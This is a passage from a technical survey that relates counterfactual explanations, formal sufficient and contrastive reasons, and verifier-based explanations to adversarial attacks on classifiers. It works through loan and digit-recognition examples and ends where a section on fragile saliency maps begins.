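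They then use an attribution method to explain one of these wrong labels. They replace the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean photograph, rather than blacking them out, so the test image stays realistic. They measure how much of the trigger the map highlights, whether the wrong label disappears, and whether the true class's score recovers. Yang and colleagues added the last check because an attribution derived from an attack might suppress the wrong class without restoring the right one, which would make it look better than it is.

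Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. AGI and the average of gradients over noisy copies were the best at locating the trigger, although AGI's random choice of wrong classes made it less stable. This is good evidence that following an attack can identify a real cause. However, all nine methods were better at lowering the wrong class's score than at restoring the true class's score. The study did not test BIG or any mask-based method.

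A planted trigger is also an easy test for an explanation computed by attacking the model. The trigger causes the label and is also the easiest feature to change to flip it, so a method that finds only the features most vulnerable to attack would still find the trigger. Shah and colleagues' two-block digits would be a harder test, because the explanation may well highlight the uninformative block, as the plain gradient did.

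## The smallest change that flips a decision

BIG uses the nearest input with a different label as its baseline, and Greedy-AS ranks features by how small a change can flip the decision. A counterfactual explanation shows the user the change itself. The standard method for computing one, from Wachter and colleagues, closely resembles two well-known attacks, and on a linear model all three can return the same change.

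### Three ways to set up the search

Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′).

Here s is the score the user wants, d is a distance and λ is a weight. The program solves this for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to s. The search can get stuck, so the program runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

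Carlini and Wagner put the weight on a different loss. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ),

where every feature of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. The loss ℓ is the amount by which the highest rival score exceeds the target class's score, or zero if the target is already ahead. They use a binary search to find the smallest c that works.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dispense with the weight. Their attack treats the model as linear near the current input and jumps to the point where a linear model would have its boundary:

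δ = −f(x) · g/‖g‖²,

with g the gradient at x. If the label has not changed, it recomputes the gradient and jumps again. At the end it multiplies the total change by 1.02, so that the input crosses the boundary instead of landing on it. With more than two classes, each jump heads for the rival whose approximate boundary is nearest. When Wachter and colleagues wrote of a counterfactual by a different name, they were referring to this attack.

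### Solving all three for a linear score

Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, and let m be the amount by which it falls short of zero. For the refused loan applicant, m = 1 and w = (2, −1, 0.5), so ‖w‖² = 5.25. DeepFool reaches the nearest boundary point under L2 in one step, m·w/‖w‖², which is a change of (0.381, −0.190, 0.095). It then multiplies this change by 1.02, which raises the score to 0.02, and the bank approves the loan.

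Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived the corresponding formula for Wachter's method. They measure distance by squared L2 length and attach the weight to the distance instead of the error, so their λ is 1 divided by Wachter's. The quantity to minimise is then (w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖². Setting its derivative to zero gives

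(w·δ − m)·w + λδ = 0, and therefore δ = m·w/(λ + ‖w‖²).

The edit points in the same direction as DeepFool's but is always shorter. It leaves the score short of the target by λm/(λ + ‖w‖²), and reaches the boundary only in the limit as λ goes to 0.

For Carlini and Wagner's attack, suppose the two classes have scores f and −f. The loss is then −2f while the bank still refuses, and the same kind of calculation gives δ = c·w. This change reaches the boundary when c = m/‖w‖², or about 0.190. A larger c gives the same solution, because the loss is zero at the boundary and moving past it only adds distance.

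The methods differ here because their losses have different slopes. The squared error flattens out as the score approaches the target, so the distance term always outweighs it near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's loss keeps the same slope all the way to the boundary and is flat beyond it. Many current methods use neither. *Counterfactual Training*, a 2026 paper on teaching models to have plausible counterfactuals, describes cross-entropy as the conventional choice. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the score rises past the point where the decision flips, so the search can overshoot. The table compares the results for the loan applicant.

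| Method | Weight | Change to (income, debt, years) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | λ = 5 | (+0.195, −0.098, +0.049) | −0.488 |
| Squared error | λ = 0.5 | (+0.348, −0.174, +0.087) | −0.087 |
| Squared error | λ = 0.05 | (+0.377, −0.189, +0.094) | −0.009 |
| Cross-entropy | λ = 0.5 | (+0.655, −0.328, +0.164) | +0.719 |
| Carlini and Wagner | c = 0.1 | (+0.200, −0.100, +0.050) | −0.475 |
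| Carlini and Wagner | c = 0.191 or more | (+0.381, −0.190, +0.095) | 0 |
| DeepFool | none | (+0.389, −0.194, +0.097) | +0.020 |

An applicant who followed the λ = 0.5 advice exactly would be refused again. The bank can avoid this by lowering λ, or by aiming for a score of about 0.1 instead of 0. If the bank used cross-entropy with the same λ, she would get the loan, but each change she had to make would be 72% larger than necessary.

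The choice of loss also matters on real networks. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on handwritten digits and found cross-entropy the worst, although it was the usual choice in earlier attacks. With a randomly chosen target class, cross-entropy produced edits with an average L2 length of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for a loss based on the difference between scores. They also found that a large c, which is harmless in the linear case, leads to longer edits on a deep network. The optimiser's first steps move quickly towards the target class and give too little weight to distance.

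### Checking the theorems

Pawelczyk and colleagues state that, for linear scores, Wachter's counterfactual coincides as λ goes to 0 with Carlini and Wagner's adversarial example if c = m/‖w‖², and with DeepFool's if the target score is 0. The results for the loan model match both statements, apart from DeepFool's extra 2%.

The condition on c is stricter than it needs to be, since any larger value also works. The published proof uses δ = c·w for every c, but when c exceeds m/‖w‖², that δ is no longer the minimum. With c = 1, this δ would raise income by 2 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the true solution stays at the boundary.

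A preprint of the same paper, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), contains a more serious error. The appendix drops a factor of 1/λ when inverting a matrix and obtains δ = m·w·λ/(λ + ‖w‖²). From this it derives a finite "optimal" weight, λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), which is supposed to put the counterfactual exactly on the boundary. For the loan model this weight is 1.235, which under the correct formula leaves the applicant's score at −0.190, so she is still refused. The preprint also says that the optimal weight can be negative, which would reward distance instead of penalising it.

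The published version restores the missing factor and replaces the finite weight with the limit as λ goes to 0. The equivalences still hold because the preprint's two errors cancel, giving the same final edit, m·w/‖w‖². The published version still has a smaller mistake. It says to increase λ until the score reaches the target, which is right for Wachter's original objective but wrong once λ multiplies the distance.

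Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper limits on how far apart the edits can be for any λ, and report that no pair in their experiments exceeded them. These limits can be very loose. For the loan applicant with λ = 0.5 and c = 0.190, the two edits are 0.038 apart, while the limit is 4.15, even though no two applicants in this model can be more than 1.73 apart. As λ shrinks, the edits converge but the limit grows towards infinity, because it allows for a difference at right angles to w that neither edit contains. The evidence for the equivalence is therefore the pair of exact formulas, and the experimental check against the limits adds little to it.

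### Advice or noise

All the edits so far have used L2, which changes every feature in proportion to its weight. The smallest L1 edit raises only income, by 0.5. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) adds a safety margin to the dual-norm formula for the size of the smallest edit, so that small disturbances don't reverse the new decision. If each entry on the applicant's form might be off by up to 0.05, the worst case lowers her score by 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.175 points, so she would need to raise her income by 0.5875.

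With three features, even the L2 edit gives acceptable advice: earn more, owe less, and stay in the job a little longer. With many features, the norms give very different results. Suppose the bank also records 1,000 minor details, each with a weight of 0.05, and adjusts the constant so that the applicant's score is still −1.

| Norm | Change in income | Change in each minor detail | Share of the gain from minor details |
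|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| L2 | 0.258 | 0.0065 | 32% |
| L-infinity | 0.019 | 0.019 | 93% |

The L1 edit can still be described in one sentence. The L-infinity edit is a list of 1,003 tiny adjustments, most of them to details that hardly matter individually. The same kind of edit to a photograph would look like faint noise. All three edits flip the same decision, so we can't tell from their appearance alone whether an adviser or an attacker computed them. A fraudster may prefer the L1 edit too, since it requires only one false entry.

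Wachter and colleagues criticised the attack literature for using unsuitable distances that favour small changes to many variables. The scaled L1 distance they suggested instead uses each feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ|/MADₖ.

The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. If five applicants have incomes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.3, the distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.6, and the MAD is 0.1. The one rich applicant doesn't affect the MAD but raises the standard deviation to 0.28. Dividing by the MAD makes a change of a given size count less in features that vary a lot between people and more in features that hardly vary.

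In a linear model, changing the feature with the largest product of weight and MAD moves the score furthest per unit of scaled distance. If the MAD is 0.1 for income, 0.25 for debt and 0.2 for years employed, the products are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1. Debt is therefore the first feature to change, although income has twice its weight. Paying off the whole debt adds 0.9 to the applicant's score, and raising her income by 0.05 adds the remaining 0.1. Together, these changes have a scaled distance of 4.1, compared with 5 for raising income alone. A yes-or-no feature has a MAD of zero unless the two answers are equally common, so the formula needs a special rule to avoid dividing by zero.

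Wachter and colleagues show how the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what values each student would have needed to get an average prediction, and allowed race to take only its two valid codes. The table gives the answers for one student.

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
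|---|---|---|
| None (the student's record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| L2 | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| L2 scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| L1 scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Plain L2 produces an impossible grade average for one student and a negative one for another. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so changing them adds little to the distance. Scaling removes these impossible values, and L1 then reduces the answer to a single change. Most of the improvement in this example comes from the scaling rather than the switch to L1.

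### Searching among realistic inputs

An edit that is small by any of these distances can still produce an input unlike anything in the data. One attack and one explanation method address this in nearly the same way. Both use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic examples from a short list of numbers called a latent code, and make small changes to the code instead of the input.

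The attack came first. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator G and an inverter I, which finds the code for a given input. The attack looks for the nearest code whose generated input gets a different label:

minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The search samples codes at random from a thin shell around I(x), turns each one into an input and runs the classifier on it. If no label changes, it tries a slightly larger shell. If any do, it returns the input with a changed label whose code is closest to I(x). The search doesn't need gradients from the classifier.

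The resulting digits differ in their strokes, not in scattered dots. In one case, thickening the bottom stroke and thinning the one above it changed the classifier's prediction to 2. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 changed another classifier's prediction to 3. Zhao and colleagues wanted such examples to help people interpret a classifier as well as test it, an aim usually associated with explanations. But the search does not check that the true label stays the same. The method changed a photograph's predicted label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening the roof and narrowing the building, and a person might well agree with the new label.

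The explanation method is C-CHVAE, which Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019) introduced in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*. It uses a variational autoencoder, which learns the encoder and the generator together, and searches in widening shells in the same way. It holds some features fixed, such as age, and these influence which codes count as neighbours, so the advice for a 22-year-old depends on what is typical at that age.

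A simple test by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci shows why this can help. They drew points from three clusters and used a classifier that approves any point whose second coordinate is above 6. For one of the clusters, two earlier methods gave the sparse answer, changing only the second coordinate, but their answers landed in a corner with no data. Most of C-CHVAE's answers lay inside a cluster.

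On two sets of credit data, C-CHVAE's suggestions resembled real approved applicants more than those of the other methods did, but they were generally harder to achieve. Difficulty here is the number of percentiles an applicant has to move, so going from the 40th percentile of income to the 95th has a difficulty of 55.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that C-CHVAE and Zhao and colleagues' attack have the same objective if both use the same generator and inverter and no feature is held fixed. The proof substitutes δ for the change in the code, which makes the two formulas identical. The proof is correct, but letting every feature change removes the part of C-CHVAE that Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci designed for giving people advice. A second result shows that the distance between the two methods' outputs is at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the radii at which the searches succeed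 and L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance. This limit would hold even if the two edits pointed in opposite directions, so it does not show that the edits are alike.

### Comparing the edits on real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. Adult contains 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains 10,000 criminal defendants, and the task is to decide on bail. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. The logistic regression's accuracy was 83% on Adult, 84% on COMPAS and 71% on German Credit, and the network's was one percentage point higher on each.

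They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, used the L2 norm throughout and turned unfavourable decisions into favourable ones. To compare two edits, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between them. The table shows the averages for the neural networks.

| Counterfactual method | Attack | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Carlini and Wagner | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
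| Wachter | DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Wachter | Natural adversarial examples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE | Carlini and Wagner | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE | Natural adversarial examples | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Wachter's counterfactuals are closer to the two gradient attacks than to the attack that corresponds to C-CHVAE. How a method searches predicts the edit it makes, whether it was designed to explain or to attack. This is good evidence that the gradient methods are similar in practice, because the networks are nonlinear and the theorems do not cover them.

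The near-perfect agreement in the last row is less informative because the two methods were almost the same algorithm in these experiments. The attack used C-CHVAE's own autoencoder, and C-CHVAE could change every feature. The agreement mainly shows that random sampling made little difference.

The figures for logistic regression are more puzzling. With a linear score, Wachter's method and both gradient attacks should move exactly along w, so their rank correlations should be 1. The measured values ranged from 0.88 to 0.95, and on COMPAS and German Credit most were lower than for the neural networks. The optimiser may be responsible. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran Wachter's method with Adam, which rescales each feature's step by the recent size of its derivative, so the first steps change all features by similar amounts. If the search stops as soon as the label flips, the total changes remain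 somewhat similar in size. They do not investigate the gap, but it suggests that how a program runs the search can matter as much as the formula it minimises.

They also counted how often two edits nearly matched, meaning that the root-mean-square difference per feature was below 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. Wachter's method was similar to DeepFool and to Carlini and Wagner's attack by this measure too. The 0.1 threshold is too loose for judging advice, however. For example, a loan applicant with a score of −0.5 would need to raise her income by 0.25 under the L1 edit. Under the L2 edit, she would need to raise her income by 0.19, cut her debt by 0.095 and have been employed slightly longer. The root-mean-square difference is 0.07, so these would count as the same edit.

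From these results, Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether institutions that issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models.

### Where the equivalence stops

The exact result depends on a linear score and can fail with a single curved feature. Suppose a bank's score is the square of income minus 0.36, so the bank lends at incomes of 0.6 and above. For an applicant with an income of 0.3, the score is −0.27 and the derivative is 0.6. DeepFool therefore raises income by 0.45, to 0.75, and stops because the decision has flipped. With suitable weights, the other two methods find the true minimum, a rise of 0.3.

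Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their method, DeepFool, may miss the smallest edit, although it came much closer than the fast gradient sign method. On one digit network, DeepFool's average edit was a fifth as long. Carlini and Wagner later found even shorter edits. On digits, the average L2 length was 1.36 for their attack and 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the averages were 0.17 and 0.85, a fivefold difference. On a linear model, the two attacks would have differed by only 2%.

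Even Carlini and Wagner's method does not guarantee the smallest possible edit. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), most methods for computing counterfactuals are also heuristics. If a bank tells an applicant that raising their income to £45,000 is the smallest change that would reverse its decision, that is usually just the smallest change its program found.

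Fixed features are easier to handle. If the loan applicant cannot change her years employed, the smallest L2 edit to the other two features is (+0.4, −0.2), which is slightly longer than before. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that the formulas still hold if derivatives are taken only with respect to the features that can change. The equivalence then requires the attacker to accept the same restriction, but an attacker who can falsify any entry has no reason to accept it. In the experiments, every method could change every feature, including age, race and sex in the Adult data. This made the comparison fair, but some of the counterfactuals may have called for changes that nobody could make.

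An edit to a fixed feature can still be informative. In Wachter and colleagues' law school example, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white under all three distances. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant, since a smaller change to another feature may have been enough.

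Some changes are possible separately but not together. *P$^2$CE* (2026) gives the example of a young person with large investments, a combination too unusual to include in an explanation. C-CHVAE handles such cases by staying close to the data, but it does not model cause and effect.

The best advice can change considerably when one feature affects another. Suppose staying in a job brings pay rises, so that each 0.1 added to years employed also adds 0.05 to income. An extra unit of employment is then worth 1.5 points instead of 0.5. The smallest set of actions under L2 is now to raise income by 0.276 through other means, cut debt by 0.138 and extend employment by 0.207, more than twice the extension in the original edit. Wachter and colleagues' method does not account for this because it treats each feature as if it could change without affecting the others. That assumption is correct for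 a fraudster filling in a form, because typing in a longer employment history does not change the income on the line above. The fraudster's smallest edit is still (+0.381, −0.190, +0.095). Some researchers now add causal knowledge to the attack itself. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), for example, does this to explain image classifiers.

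## The logical duality between sufficient reasons and decision flips

A gradient search can find a small edit that flips a decision, but it usually cannot prove that no smaller edit would work. Logic-based methods can provide such proofs for small models. They find sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee a decision when held fixed, and contrastive reasons, which are minimal sets that can flip it when free to change. A set is minimal if removing any feature stops it from working, although another reason for the same decision may have fewer features. In the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) describes the two kinds as answers to "Why?" and "Why not?". Marques-Silva argues for guarantees because popular methods can produce an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a refused one.

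### Each family of reasons determines the other

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (a) and either owns a home (b) or has a guarantor (c). One applicant has all three. Fixing a and b guarantees approval regardless of c, and fixing a and c guarantees it regardless of b. Fixing only b and c does not, because the bank would refuse if the income disappeared. The sufficient reasons are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}. Losing a flips the decision, and so does losing both b and c, but losing only b or only c does not. The contrastive reasons are therefore {a} and {b, c}.

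A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. It is minimal if removing any member would leave one of the sets unhit. The minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons {a, b} and {a, c} are {a}, because a belongs to both, and {b, c}, which takes one member from each. These are the contrastive reasons. Conversely, a minimal set that hits both {a} and {b, c} must contain a and either b or c, which gives the two sufficient reasons.

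The same relation holds for every classifier. When some features are fixed and the rest are free to change, the decision can flip exactly when the free features include an entire contrastive reason. Fixing a set of features therefore guarantees the decision exactly when the set contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that guarantee the decision, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons. A similar argument shows that the contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

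An attacker can read the smallest L0 edit directly from the contrastive reasons. Changing a is enough to get this applicant refused. An attacker who cannot change a has to change both b and c.

The three-feature loan model has the same structure. If every feature can take any value from 0 to 1, the refused applicant's sufficient reasons are {income, debt} and {income, years employed}. The contrastive reasons are {income} and {debt, years employed}, because clearing the debt and staying in the job longer would together add 1.15 to the score, more than the 1 needed.

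There can be far more reasons of one kind than of the other. Suppose a bank approves applicants who meet at least one condition from each of 20 pairs. An applicant who meets all 40 conditions has 20 contrastive reasons, one for each pair, but 2²⁰ (1,048,576) sufficient reasons, since each consists of one condition from every pair.

### Explanations that hold for every input

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a version of the duality that does not depend on any particular applicant. An absolute explanation of a prediction is a minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values gets that prediction. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values gets a different prediction. Two sets break each other if they give different values to at least one feature.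 The theorem is that every absolute explanation of a prediction breaks every counterexample to it.

An explanation and a counterexample must disagree about at least one feature. If they did not, some input would have all the values in both. The model would have to give this input the explained prediction because of the explanation and a different prediction because of the counterexample, which is impossible because a function gives each input only one output.

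For the rule "a and (b or c)", the absolute explanations of approval are {a = yes, b = yes} and {a = yes, c = yes}, and the counterexamples are {a = no} and {b = no, c = no}. These match the sufficient and contrastive reasons, respectively, for an applicant who has all three. For an applicant with a steady income (a) and a home (b) but no guarantor (c), the only sufficient reason is {a, b}, and the contrastive reasons are {a} and {b}. Losing the home alone would get her refused, because she already meets the c = no half of the counterexample {b = no, c = no}.

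Ignatiev and colleagues use this to construct adversarial examples. They take the counterexample closest to the input, copy its values into the input and leave the other features unchanged. They define an adversarial example only as the closest input with a different prediction, so their definition also covers counterfactual explanations.

### Listing every explanation

Their algorithm finds all the absolute explanations of a prediction by alternating between guesses and counterexamples. For approval under the bank's rule, it could run as follows:

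1. It starts with the empty set and asks a solver whether approval is guaranteed with nothing fixed. The solver returns a refused applicant with none of the three.
2. It removes values from this applicant as long as the rest still force a refusal, which leaves the counterexample {b = no, c = no}.
3. It guesses a smallest set that breaks this counterexample, {b = yes}. The solver returns a refused applicant with a home and a guarantor but no income, which reduces to {a = no}.
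4. It guesses a smallest set that breaks both counterexamples, {a = yes, b = yes}. The solver confirms that this guarantees approval, so the algorithm saves it as an explanation.
5. It does the same with {a = yes, c = yes}, then stops because no new minimal guesses remain.

Three of these operations are NP-hard: checking a guess, checking whether a value can be removed from a counterexample, and finding a smallest hitting set. No known method solves every NP-hard problem quickly. The number of sets to list can also grow exponentially, as the example with 20 pairs shows. Marques-Silva objects to treating such problems as hopeless in practice, since modern solvers for logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables. Progress has been much slower for neural networks.

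Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on small ReLU networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 6. They made every pixel black or white and let only a chosen patch vary. The patch had 20 pixels for an image of a 5 and seven for an image of a 6. The 5 had 20 one-pixel explanations and one counterexample, in which the whole patch was white and the network predicted a 6. The 6 had seven one-pixel explanations and one counterexample, in which the patch was black.

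This is the simplest form of the duality. The network predicts a 5 as long as at least one pixel in the patch is black, so each black pixel is sufficient and only whitening all of them flips the label. The explanations also depend on the other 764 pixels staying as they are in that image. A single black pixel does not make a 5 in general, so the demonstration illustrates the theorem, but its explanations do not hold over the whole input space.

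### Sufficient reasons within a distance

Sufficient reasons without a distance limit are very demanding for images because they must guarantee the label whatever values the other pixels take, including combinations that look like noise. Adversarial attacks usually limit distance, and Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, added the same limit to the reasons. A distance-restricted sufficient reason is an irreducible set of features that, when fixed, rules out every adversarial example within distance ε of the input. Under this limit, a contrastive reason is an irreducible set of features that, when changed, can flip the decision within ε. The duality still holds for any given norm and ε.

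For the refused loan applicant, limiting the largest change to any feature gives these reasons:

| Limit ε | Contrastive reasons | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | the empty set |
| 0.35 | {income, debt} | {income}, {debt} |
| 0.45 | {income, debt}, {income, years} | {income}, {debt, years} |
| 0.6 | {income} | {income} |
| 1 | {income}, {debt, years} | {income, debt}, {income, years} |

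At a distance of 0.25, no allowed change wins the loan, so no feature needs to be held fixed. At 0.35, debt alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal, but at 0.6 it is not part of any sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is therefore incomplete without its distance. The number of sufficient reasons in the table also falls from two to one as the distance grows, which contradicts a remark by Huang and Marques-Silva that it never falls. They prove only the weaker result that a set of features that can flip the decision within one distance can also flip it within any larger distance.

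Such a reason can be computed with a robustness verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. The procedure starts with every feature fixed, then releases them one at a time, calling the verifier after each release. If the verifier finds an adversarial example, the procedure fixes that feature again. Otherwise, it leaves the feature free. One call per feature is enough because releasing more features later can only make flips easier, so a feature that had to stay fixed never needs another check.

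Suppose ε = 0.45 and the procedure tries to release years employed, debt and income in that order. It can release years employed and debt, since together they add at most 0.675 to the score, but releasing income as well would allow a flip, so the result is {income}. If it tries income first, it releases income and must then keep the other two, so the result is {debt, years employed}. Both results are correct, but the second has twice as many features.

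An ordinary gradient attack cannot replace the verifier, because the attack may miss an existing adversarial example, and the procedure would then release a feature that matters. A verifier timeout is safer because the procedure then keeps the feature fixed. The final set still guarantees the decision, but it may contain unnecessary features.

### How far verifiers scale

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the procedure on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier methods, which set no distance limit, could handle about 20 ReLUs. Computing one reason took between 1.5 seconds and 4.8 hours, and some calls reached the 80-minute time limit.

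Images have hundreds of inputs, so the order in which the procedure tries them matters more. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) measures how much deleting or inverting each pixel changes the model's confidence, then tries the least sensitive pixels first. On digits, this reduced the average sufficient reason from 294 pixels with a random order to 181. The importance score sets the order, as it does in attacks on text to save edits, but the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier.

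*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which tries to release many pixels in one verifier call and splits the batch only if the verifier cannot prove the release safe. It also ranks pixels by bounds on how far changes within ε could lower the predicted class's score. For a convolutional network that reads traffic signs, the average time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds, and the average size of a reason fell from 569 to 356 pixels. *FAME* (2026) still described VeriX+ as the best compromise between size and time, but proposed a method that doesn't need to order the pixels.

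Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network instead. They merge neurons that behave similarly and replace them with bounds wide enough to cover the error. If a set is sufficient for the smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, they test the apparent adversarial example on the original network. If it does not work there, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. This cut the average time by 41% on digits, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on traffic signs.

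The table shows what each method achieved, with ε measured on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range. The methods were tested on different networks, so the results are not a ranking.

| Method | Images and network | ε | Average reason | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Digits, 20 hidden units | 0.05 | 181 of 784 pixels | 175 s |
| VeriX | Traffic signs, small convolutional network | 0.005 | 357 of 1,024 | 854 s |
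| VeriX+ | Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 356 of 1,024 | 251 s |
| VeriX+ | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.01 | 554 of 1,024 | 371 s |
| Merged neurons | Digits, 1,400 hidden units | 0.01 | 204 of 784, stopping at 100 s | 122 s |
| Merged neurons | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024, stopping at 1,000 s | 1,181 s |
| Merged neurons | Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024, stopping at 10,000 s | 10,235 s |

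Some of these distances are very small. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. The distance used for CIFAR-10, 0.001, is about a quarter of one step, so the merged-neuron guarantee covers no ordinary image file other than the original. Bassan and colleagues chose this distance because the network was not very robust.

Explanations are weaker for larger networks because the verifier often cannot decide whether a flip exists. VeriX handled a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs in about two and a half hours per image, but only by using a faster, less conclusive verifier. On the small digit network, the same shortcut increased the average reason from 181 pixels to 331. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) show in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that, on a digit network with about 230,000 ReLUs, so many verifier calls run out of time that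 the standard reason covers much of the image. Their method, FaVeX, separates the pixels for which it found a flip from those it could not decide. In their example, the first group is small and points to a recognisable change from one digit to another. FaVeX finds these flips faster by running an adversarial attack on the released pixels, so the explanation again depends partly on how good the attack is. The networks in these large tests were also trained to make robustness easier to prove, which ordinary networks are not.

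Exact results about the smallest contrastive reason are harder still, because a verifier has to rule out every combination of pixels, and a digit image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports that, for a network with 1,536 neurons, its method proved 39 of 74 candidate images safe against any change to five pixels, and 19 of 66 safe against any change to six. Every contrastive reason for the first group of proven images therefore has more than five pixels, and for the second group more than six. For reasons without a distance limit, *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a network layer by layer instead of as one large formula.

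### Reading a reason with hundreds of pixels

The duality helps explain why these sufficient reasons are so large. A sufficient reason must contain at least one pixel from every contrastive reason. If 200 pixels could each flip the label on their own, every sufficient reason would include all 200, even if most of them looked irrelevant to a person. A large sufficient reason can therefore be a sign that the model is easy to attack in many separate places.

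Results from VeriX+ fit this account. On correctly classified digits, the average reason had 177 pixels for an ordinary network and 128 for an adversarially trained one. A more robust network needs fewer fixed pixels by definition, though Wu and colleagues may also be right in suggesting that the trained network has learned which pixels hold the key information. When the ordinary network was wrong, the average reason had 399 pixels, presumably because many of those inputs lie close to a decision boundary. The size of a reason is therefore useful even to someone who cannot interpret the pixels. A simple classifier that used only this size and the model's confidence told right predictions from wrong ones with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs.

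The set is less helpful for explaining why the model made its decision. It does not rank its pixels by importance, and processing the pixels in a different order could produce a different set. A feature missing from one sufficient reason may still affect the model's decision. The loan applicant's reason {income, debt} leaves out years employed, which appears in the equally valid {income, years employed}. This weakens the VeriX paper's suggestion that a medical model's bias would show up as skin tone in the explanation. The procedure could return a reason without skin tone even if changing skin tone can help flip the diagnosis. An auditor would have to check whether skin tone appears in any contrastive reason, which by the duality is the same as checking whether it appears in any sufficient reason.

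The released pixels can be more informative than the fixed ones. On traffic signs, VeriX often released everything outside the sign, which proves that small changes to the background cannot affect the label. But "small" here means 0.5% of the brightness range, or about one brightness step in an image file, so the proof does not rule out that a sticker next to the sign would change the label.

Wu and colleagues use the adversarial examples that the verifier finds to make the fixed pixels easier to interpret. Each fixed pixel has an adversarial example, whose label is a class that the pixel helps to rule out. For a handwritten 1, they colour the pixels that help to rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2. Some of these pixels lie in the empty background, where white strokes would create another digit. The examples are not minimal edits, however. Each can change the fixed pixel and any of the pixels already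 released, so it may look like the faint noise of an ordinary L-infinity attack.

People may still not understand the result. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that people struggle to reason with many concepts at once, and the VeriX+ paper leaves the question of whether its explanations are useful to people for future work. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaces pixels with concepts that a person can name, and looks for the fewest concepts that preserve a prediction or whose erasure changes it. These reasons are much easier to read, but they only describe the effect of erasing concepts, and an attacker can change the pixels in other ways.

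## Fragile saliency maps and what robust training does to them

A change to an input that is too small to flip a network's decision can still change the explanation of that decision. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, built attacks that make such changes. In one example, a network correctly recognises a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the region highlighted in the saliency map moves from the truck to a cloud above it.

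### Changing the image and keeping the label

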